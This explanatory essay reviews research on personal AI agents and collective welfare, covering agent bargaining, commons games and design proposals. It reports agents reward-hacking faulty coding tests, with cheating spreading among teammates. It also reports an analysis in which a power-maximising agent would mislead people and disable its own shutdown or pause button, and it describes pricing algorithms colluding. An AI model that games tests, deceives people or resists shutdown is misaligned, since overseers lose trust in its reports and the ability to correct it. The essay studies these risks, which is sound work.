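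Project Deal shows that a stronger agent can get its user a better price. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

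The participants hardly noticed the difference, rating Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The sample was small and consisted of Anthropic employees who volunteered, but the result challenges Krier's expectation that competition will lead users to abandon agents that serve them badly. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents may negotiate far more often than people do, which could turn small advantages into large ones.

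### Bargaining among thousands

The 1,000 users could replace their separate deals with one contract that requires everyone to hold back and takes effect only if all of them sign. Each user would then end up at 0 instead of −1. But any one user could demand payment for her signature, because the other 999 would each gain 1 from it. If they went ahead without her, she would end up at 0.998 and they would each end up at −0.002, so each user would prefer to be the one who doesn't sign.

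Krier proposes bargaining clubs to deal with such hold-outs. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer. He argues that homeowners wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and an inflated figure could prevent the deal. This is true for most homeowners, but if everyone has to consent, the common price must be at least as high as the highest figure entered, so whoever enters that figure can raise the price. Krier would also tax people on the value they claim, which would make exaggerating expensive.

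The main obstacle is private information. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when each person alone knows what a deal is worth to them, and everyone has a veto, the chance of completing a worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows, whatever procedure the group uses. Faster communication doesn't change this. It might help if agents could prove what their users would accept, but a loyal agent has a reason to hide that information, and revealing it counted as a failure in Li and Shi's test of loyalty.

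A user may also want her agent to be less willing to compromise than she is. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that this could become a race to the bottom. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $60. The seller tells his agent to refuse anything below $55, and the buyer tells hers to refuse anything above $45. Each instruction would have been sensible if the other side had been flexible, but together they prevent a deal that would have left the two people $20 better off in total.

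Bargaining can itself become the shared resource that agents overuse. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on the AI and economics blog Strange Loop Canon, simulates customers looking for contractors. When a few customers had agents, the agents found them better matches. When everyone had one, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. The figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the mechanism is the same as in the commons example.

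A fee would work there too. If each action cost 2, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone, an agent would act only when the action was worth more than 2 to its user, and nobody would have to negotiate. But somebody would need the authority to charge the fee and enough information to set it at 2, so the thousand users would be relying on a common institution as well as on their own agents.

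Easier bargaining can also hurt people outside the bargain. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations. Sellers' agents may be able to form a cartel as easily as residents' agents can form a coalition.

### Preferences an agent can't know

All these bargains assume that an agent knows what its user would accept. Hadfield and Koh compare telling an agent what you want to writing a contract, because in both cases nobody can cover every situation in advance. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

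Mistakes like this may matter little to a market as a whole. If they are random and independent, and each buyer is small, they cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if many agents make the same mistake, such as favouring one marketplace, prices can become misleading for everyone. Shared mistakes seem likely when a few companies supply the models behind most agents.

Agents' errors in representing people may also outweigh the benefits of a wider search. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search for a compatible partner among infinitely many other stand-ins. When personality has enough dimensions, small errors in each stand-in add up, and a person would do better to meet just two people face to face.

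### Experiments with many agents

Researchers have begun to test populations of language-model agents in games where individual and collective interests conflict. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told three small commercial models to be either selfish or public-spirited, then had them write strategies and turn those into code. One of the games, about contributing to a public good, is the commons example with fewer players and 2 added to every payoff.

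They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two attitudes. The users' agents played in groups, and users tended to copy others who had earned more. The table shows the outcome after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total and 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
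|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a renewable resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the commons example, 4% welfare would leave the average user at −0.96. Small groups did better partly because each player bears more of the harm from their own selfishness. In the public-good game, a player gains 0.5 by acting selfishly in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that some groups of four consist entirely of cooperators, who earn enough that other users copy them.

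These agents were anonymous and couldn't communicate, so they couldn't make the bargains Krier describes. The experiment shows what may happen without institutions for such bargaining, though the paper warns against treating it as a forecast. Results also varied by model. When every strategy in the public-good game was selfish, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies still kept welfare fairly high, while GPT-5.4 Mini's produced nearly the worst possible result.

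Agents can also deplete a resource even when preserving it would serve their own users. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model share an energy reserve that refills over time. Each agent had to keep its own electricity supply going and couldn't communicate with the others. The agents preserved the reserve when their total demand didn't exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they should have cut back, but their early requests averaged 21% above it. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, and the agents had less energy later.

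Calculations with the same rules showed that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to the future. The agents therefore failed to act in their own interest, and a more far-sighted model might do better. Greater foresight wouldn't help in the commons example, where acting is each user's best choice.

Communication doesn't guarantee success either. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which five agents could discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. The rules could punish large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest setting, fishing alone couldn't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted those laws down. Many people would approve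 of that refusal, but it shows that bargaining can fail to save a group when no available deal leaves everyone better off.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models tested in GovSim, the earlier version of this test, sustained the shared resource, mostly because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took. GovSim also gave all the agents equal rights, which real users rarely have.

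### Cheating that spreads

Other agents can also change how an agent behaves. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass the test, and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

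These two figures exaggerate the influence of teammates, because the agents in teams also knew that the system would accept any code that passed the tests. That information alone led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat. A fairer comparison keeps the instructions the same and adds one accepted cheat to the team's record. This raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for one model, from 9% to 86% for another and from 17% to 58% for a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

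Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. One agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In the networks, the habit didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

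Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents who saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record showed it as accepted.

The agents in Vaid's study were teammates on coding problems and didn't represent rival users. But personal agents will also see what other agents get away with. Sourbut and colleagues treat an agent's alignment with its principal as a fixed feature of the game. Vaid's results suggest that a developer who tests an agent alone may not learn how it will behave among others.

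### Do stronger agents make a stronger society?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2020 that making each person more powerful doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might speed up a harmful course it is already on. If everyone's AI pursues its user's goals well, the world could become too complicated for people to follow, making it harder for them to hold the economy accountable for their well-being. He also expects conflict over whether powerful systems are treating outsiders fairly. He would rather design systems from the start to fit into society.

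In the commons example, if better agents let each user take ten such actions instead of one, everyone ends up at −10. Each user would still want the better agent, because without it she would suffer the same harms and get none of the benefits.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that loyal AI could also help people understand their institutions, change them and draft agreements with one another. He thought that making AI good at representing people's interests in these tasks seemed like ordinary alignment with a user. He agreed that many problems would remain, but thought the remedy was mostly to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at the tasks that help guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do this work.

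Much of their disagreement depends on which abilities improve first. If agents learn to negotiate large agreements before they can do much harm to shared resources, stronger agents will help. Today's agents can sell a bicycle, but the evidence that they can reach and keep agreements in large groups is much weaker. Taraz and colleagues' office agents could talk freely but still usually failed to staff both tasks.

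In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues extended the concern to whole societies in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because each replacement can make sense to whoever chooses it. The changes can also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to weaken laws that protect workers.

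Agent bargaining runs into difficulty when people have little to bargain with. A loyal agent can get its user the best available price for her labour, but it can't make anyone need that labour. People might keep their influence through votes, shares in companies or a guaranteed income, and their agents could help them defend these. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would have to win those protections from institutions that already depend on people less and less.

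The argument rests on history and theory, and nobody has measured how far the process has gone or whether ordinary politics would stop it. But it has the same structure as the commons example. A customer's agent recommends an accountancy firm that is cheaper because it has replaced its staff with AI. The advice is good for her, and her choice makes almost no difference to how much the economy needs people. An agent that considers only her interests has no reason to advise anything else.

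## Can an agent serve its user and the whole system at once?

The customer's agent might give different advice if it had a reason to consider the accountants as well as the customer. A designer could supply that reason by changing the agent's objective, limiting what it may do for its user, or changing the institutions around it.

| Design | What someone has to know | Who sets the terms | A typical failure |
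|---|---|---|---|
| Give other people's welfare a weight | How each action affects everyone | Whoever chooses the weight | Users switch to agents without the weight |
| Limit what agents may do | Which kinds of action do harm | Lawmakers and developers | Many small harms break no rule |
| Change institutions along with agents | What people value, and how companies and markets distort it | Governments, companies and public bodies | Reform arrives too late, or powerful groups capture it |

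### A weight on everyone else

Suppose an agent maximises:

its user's welfare + λ × the total welfare of everyone else

An agent is perfectly loyal to its user if λ is 0 and treats its user like anybody else if λ is 1. In the commons example, each action leaves the agent's user 0.998 better off and the other 999 people 1.998 worse off in total, so the agent doesn't take the action if λ is greater than 0.998/1.998, or about 0.5. If all the agents count a stranger's welfare at least half as much as their user's, everyone ends up at 0 instead of −1.

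Now suppose that only some agents have this weight.

| Agents that hold back | Result for their users | Result for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.998 | −0.998 |
| 500 | −1 | 0 |
| 900 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 999 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

Each extra agent that holds back raises total welfare by 1 but leaves its own user 0.998 worse off than a loyal agent would, however many others hold back. The users of agents that hold back are better off than if every agent had acted only if more than half of the agents hold back. Some people might accept the loss, as some pay extra for renewable electricity, but a company selling considerate agents would offer each buyer a worse deal than a competitor selling loyal ones.

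A weight that works in this example can fail in others. With λ at 0.5, an agent would still take an action that benefited its user by 1 and harmed other people by a total of 1.5. Raising λ to 1 would prevent this, but the agent would then sacrifice its user whenever strangers would gain more than the user lost. Even at 0.5, it would make its user 10 units worse off to give 1,000 strangers 0.03 each, because half of their total gain is 15. If the designer told the agent to count only harm to strangers, not benefits, it would stop giving away its user's savings, but the designer would need a baseline for measuring harm, as in the case of Steve.

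The agent also has to know how much harm it does. Each person in the example loses only 0.002 from any one action, so nobody is likely to notice and complain. If the agents believed the total harm was 1 instead of 2, they would hold back only if λ were greater than 1. An agent that assumed it was the only one contacting builders might see no harm.

### Maximising human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that doesn't require an agent to know what anyone wants. The agent tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The objective covers a whole population and favours the people with the least power, whereas Yang and colleagues' joint objective covered a user and one bystander.

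The agent begins by estimating, for each person and each possible goal, the probability V that she would achieve the goal if she tried. A goal is an event, such as getting home by six, so V lies between 0 and 1, and nobody gets extra weight for unusually intense wishes. The estimate accounts for what she knows, the mistakes she makes and how other people behave.

The agent then combines these probabilities into a single number for each person. With the settings in Heitzig and Potham's experiment, it squares them and adds them up:

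X = the sum of V² over all her possible goals

Her power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of X. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes she can bring about reliably. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, X is 2 and she has 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, X is 4 × (½)² = 1 and she has 0 bits.

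Finally, the agent scores each moment by combining everyone's X:

U = −(1/X_1 + 1/X_2 + ... + 1/X_n)^1.1

A person with one certain option adds 1 to the sum in brackets, a person with two adds 0.5, and a person with 100 adds 0.01. A smaller sum gives an action a higher score, so helping the people with the fewest options raises the score most. The exponent of 1.1 discourages the agent from sacrificing people's power now for more power later. The agent is more likely to pick high-scoring actions but doesn't always pick the highest, in case the measure leaves out something important.

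Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice. Reducing Steve from two options to one adds 0.5 to the sum. If one other person already has at least two options, giving that person unlimited options subtracts at most 0.5, so it can't outweigh Steve's loss. Taking someone from one option to three can, because it subtracts about 0.67. Many small gains can also outweigh his loss. If 1,001 people each went from 1,000 options to 2,000, their combined gain would be slightly larger. A steeper formula that squared each 1/X would raise the number of people needed to just over a million, which is still small compared with the number who use AI.

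This objective doesn't favor the user, but the agent would often follow instructions anyway. Heitzig and Potham have it assume that people expect the worst from it, except where it has made a public commitment. It can therefore increase people's power by making promises, for example by labelling its buttons and then acting according to the labels.

Their analysis of simple situations suggests other useful behaviour. The agent would avoid offering people more options than they could handle. The best number is about exp(β) − 1, where β again measures how reliably people choose. That is about six options when β is 2 and 19 when β is 3. In one model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, the agent asks for confirmation twice before obeying. It would usually divide resources equally between two people, unless concentrating them produced disproportionately more power.

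Some other results are less reassuring. The agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. During a drought, for instance, it might exaggerate how many households were saving water to persuade the rest. It would generally disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable its pause button too.

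The only experiment used a small grid with one robot and one simulated person, who couldn't get through a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a simple case. The experiment couldn't test how the robot would divide power between people, because there was only one person on the grid.

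In a real society, the agent would need to model what people could attempt, how reliably they choose, which habits and norms they follow, and what they expect from one another. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could make this model convenient but inaccurate, leading to "wishful thinking". For example, an agent that overestimated how well people understood a complicated form would wrongly conclude that it had given them power, when the form had only confused them.

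The list of possible goals also matters. If the model distinguishes 50 flavours of ice cream but treats all medical care as one outcome, a person in an ice cream shop will look more powerful than a patient with a choice of treatments. So whoever writes the list makes some of the same judgements about importance that λ would require. Heitzig and Potham present the approach cautiously and call for independent attempts to find its faults.

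### Limits on what users may direct

A simpler approach is to let the agent work for its user but forbid it from helping in certain ways. Gabriel and colleagues discuss a version based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people could use AI however they liked as long as they didn't use it to harm others. They note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a similar arrangement, with "broad bounds set by society" and user choice within them.

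An agent needs much less information to obey a limit than to apply a weight. In the commons example, a rule against contacting more than three builders about one job would keep everyone at 0, and an agent could follow it by counting its own messages. But like any ban, the rule would be crude, because it would also stop users whose gain exceeded the total harm.

The harm principle alone wouldn't produce this rule. Gabriel and colleagues describe harm as consequences that injure particular people or set back important interests in which they have rights. Waiting slightly longer for a builder does neither, so the principle permits each agent to act, even though a thousand such actions leave everyone at −1. They do warn of this kind of danger, in which developers may put users ahead of non-users when the risk of harm is spread widely enough.

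A definition of harm broad enough to include any loss would forbid too much. An agent couldn't help its user apply for a job, because someone else might otherwise have got it. Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal", and ask whether an assistant disproportionately favours its user, its developer, society or itself at another's expense. An assistant fails this test if it lets its user dominate other people, or if it unduly restricts its user for a collective goal such as national security.

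They doubt that weighing benefits against harms is always the right way to settle such conflicts, because people also have rights. Suppose a user asks her agent to find out where her former partner now lives. An agent that gave some weight to his welfare would tell her if she stood to gain enough, whereas a limit based on his right to privacy would prevent this however much she gained. This is an advantage of rights, but they don't settle most everyday conflicts. For example, nobody has a right to a quick reply from a builder.

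Norms shared by all agents could cover some of the remaining cases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often decide what to do by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do. An agent that did this in the commons example would compare −1 for everyone with 0 for everyone, and hold back. It wouldn't need a value for λ, though its user would still lose out to agents that reasoned differently.

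Agents might also learn existing norms by looking for shared behaviour that people's individual desires don't explain. An agent that understood a norm such as queueing might not have interfered with the stranger on the gym's waiting list. Understanding a norm includes knowing when it doesn't apply. Edelman and colleagues describe AI moderators that enforce a rule against slurs so rigidly that they ban members of minorities who have reclaimed a slur as part of their identity.

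### Changing institutions along with agents

Edelman and colleagues argue that redesigning agents won't be enough, because the organisations that build and run them have goals of their own. For example, a person wants meaningful connection with friends, but a recommendation system records this as engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. An AI system perfectly aligned with the company could therefore work against what the person wanted. Edelman and colleagues propose full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value.

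On one view, part of the problem is that designers use preferences as the basic unit of value. People's choices reflect habit, social pressure and addiction as well as what they value. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, her choices don't show whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists can exclude choices people make when addicted or misinformed, but to decide which to exclude, they need a standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

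Preferences also leave out the reasons behind them. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because it thinks open debate helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher to protect people's dignity and safety. The groups could discuss these reasons and perhaps find a policy that respects both concerns, but the rankings show only that they disagree.

Written principles can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think plain text leaves too much open. An assistant told to "be helpful" might answer a student's take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts. The researchers want more structured records of what people value, why, and how those values relate, which they call thick models of value. These would restrict the form a value can take but leave its content open, much as grammar restricts sentences without determining what people say.

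Their most developed example is moral graph elicitation, a method from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they said they would look for chances for her to consult trusted mentors, or for ways to connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

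Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The method combines these judgements into a graph and identifies the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged wisest.

That is high agreement on such a divisive subject, though it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on the result would give better advice. The method may also be less neutral than the comparison with grammar suggests. A participant who believes scripture settles the question may see consulting mentors as a different value from her own, and a language model guided the interview that led her to it. Edelman and colleagues say researchers still need reliable ways to distinguish real help with moral questions from subtle manipulation.

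For markets, they suggest intermediaries that would negotiate on behalf of thousands of consumers. Instead of paying a subscription, an intermediary could pay an AI company according to how much its clients' lives improved by the clients' own standards. An intermediary could also change the incentives in the commons example if it controlled the agents of more than 500 of the thousand users and maximised its clients' total welfare. Most of the harm from each action would then fall on its own clients, so it would avoid those actions. But any client could still gain by leaving, and people without an intermediary would have nobody acting for them.

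Governments can be too slow to restrict what AI agents do. A company's AI might obtain permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI representatives that would know citizens' values and negotiate restrictions in real time. They acknowledge that it is unclear how such representatives could remain democratically legitimate while acting too fast for people to supervise. They also describe thick models of value as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

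### Whether to start with one user

Researchers disagree about whether to solve alignment for one user first and extend the solution later. One reason to start with one user is that every design above needs agents that reliably do what their designers intend. An agent that can't follow one person's wishes probably can't apply a weight or respect a limit either. A method that worked for one person might also work for a group that had already agreed on its goals. Christiano, in the exchange with Critch where he defended loyal AI, asked which methods of aligning AI with one person couldn't also be used by a company or government.

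Critch had rated areas of AI research by how much they might reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He thought work on aligning AI with individual users generally did little to reduce it. He also argued that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research on making AI reliable in unfamiliar situations mostly brings the release forward, leaving less time to prepare for the effects of many agents on society. Christiano replied that companies balance reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so the research would also make the released systems more reliable.

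Adding people also seems to change the problem in a more basic way. In an assistance game, the user benefits when the machine learns what she wants. Once a system combines her wishes with other people's, she may gain by misleading it, as Ben could in the vote with Ana and Chen. Giving each person an AI representative would just pass this incentive to the representative. A method could therefore be very accurate in tests with one user and still fail with a thousand.

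The order in which people adopt different kinds of agent also matters. If every agent in the commons example gave enough weight to other people's welfare from the beginning, everyone would start at 0. But once everyone has a loyal agent, the first person to switch to a considerate one loses 0.998. A government could still require the change, but it would have to persuade or overrule people who had come to rely on completely loyal agents.

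Even if researchers start early on the problem of many users, those with the most power may ignore the solution. Christiano asked why a group with a large lead in AI would choose to use methods for sharing control. Researchers can work out how to share control, but institutions would still have to make powerful groups do it.

Both sides may be partly right. Better methods for making one agent reliable should help with many agents. But research with a single user can't determine how much each person should count, how to get honest answers from people with conflicting interests, or why anyone would choose an agent that sometimes puts others first.

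### Trust and the power to set common aims

Under any of these designs, someone has to discover harms that the people affected may not notice. In the commons example, the builders would probably see the problem before any user's agent did, because they would receive all the requests. A regulator that could inspect the builders' records would have more information than a thousand agents that each saw only their own messages. Collecting such records would also mean monitoring what people ask their agents to do.

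Someone must also decide how much each person's interests count. This is obvious with λ, but a limit of three builders requires that judgement too, since it puts everyone else's waiting time ahead of the needs of a user with a leaking roof. Moral graphs give influence to the values participants consider wise, but people who reject those values still have to live with the result.

Users may find it hard to trust an agent that has other loyalties. Gabriel and colleagues say that people will follow an assistant's recommendations about their long-term goals only if they are fully confident that it is working solely to further those goals. This is hard to reconcile with their view that assistants should not be too loyal. Clear limits partly solve the problem. People trust lawyers who refuse to lie in court because they know about that limit in advance. If an agent instead gives some weight to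 other people's interests, the user can't easily tell when those interests have changed its advice. When it recommends the second-cheapest builder, she won't know whether he does better work or whether the agent is trying to spare the cheapest builder another request.

A developer could also exploit that uncertainty by steering users towards its business partners and claiming that this was better for the system as a whole. Even an honest developer would have great power if it set λ for everyone. In the commons example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.4 would make all thousand agents act, taking everyone from 0 to −1.

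Laukkonen and colleagues want to spread this power among many legitimate centres of oversight, so that no single institution controls AI systems' values. They distinguish guidance that users have agreed to from goals that experts impose on them, and would let people choose a system that simply follows instructions. This works well when the choice affects only the user, such as wanting an assistant that encourages her to exercise. But in the commons example, a user free to choose her agent's λ does best by choosing 0, and the 999 people who bear most of the harm haven't agreed to it. Preventing that would require a common rule that binds even unwilling people, and an institution with the power to enforce it.
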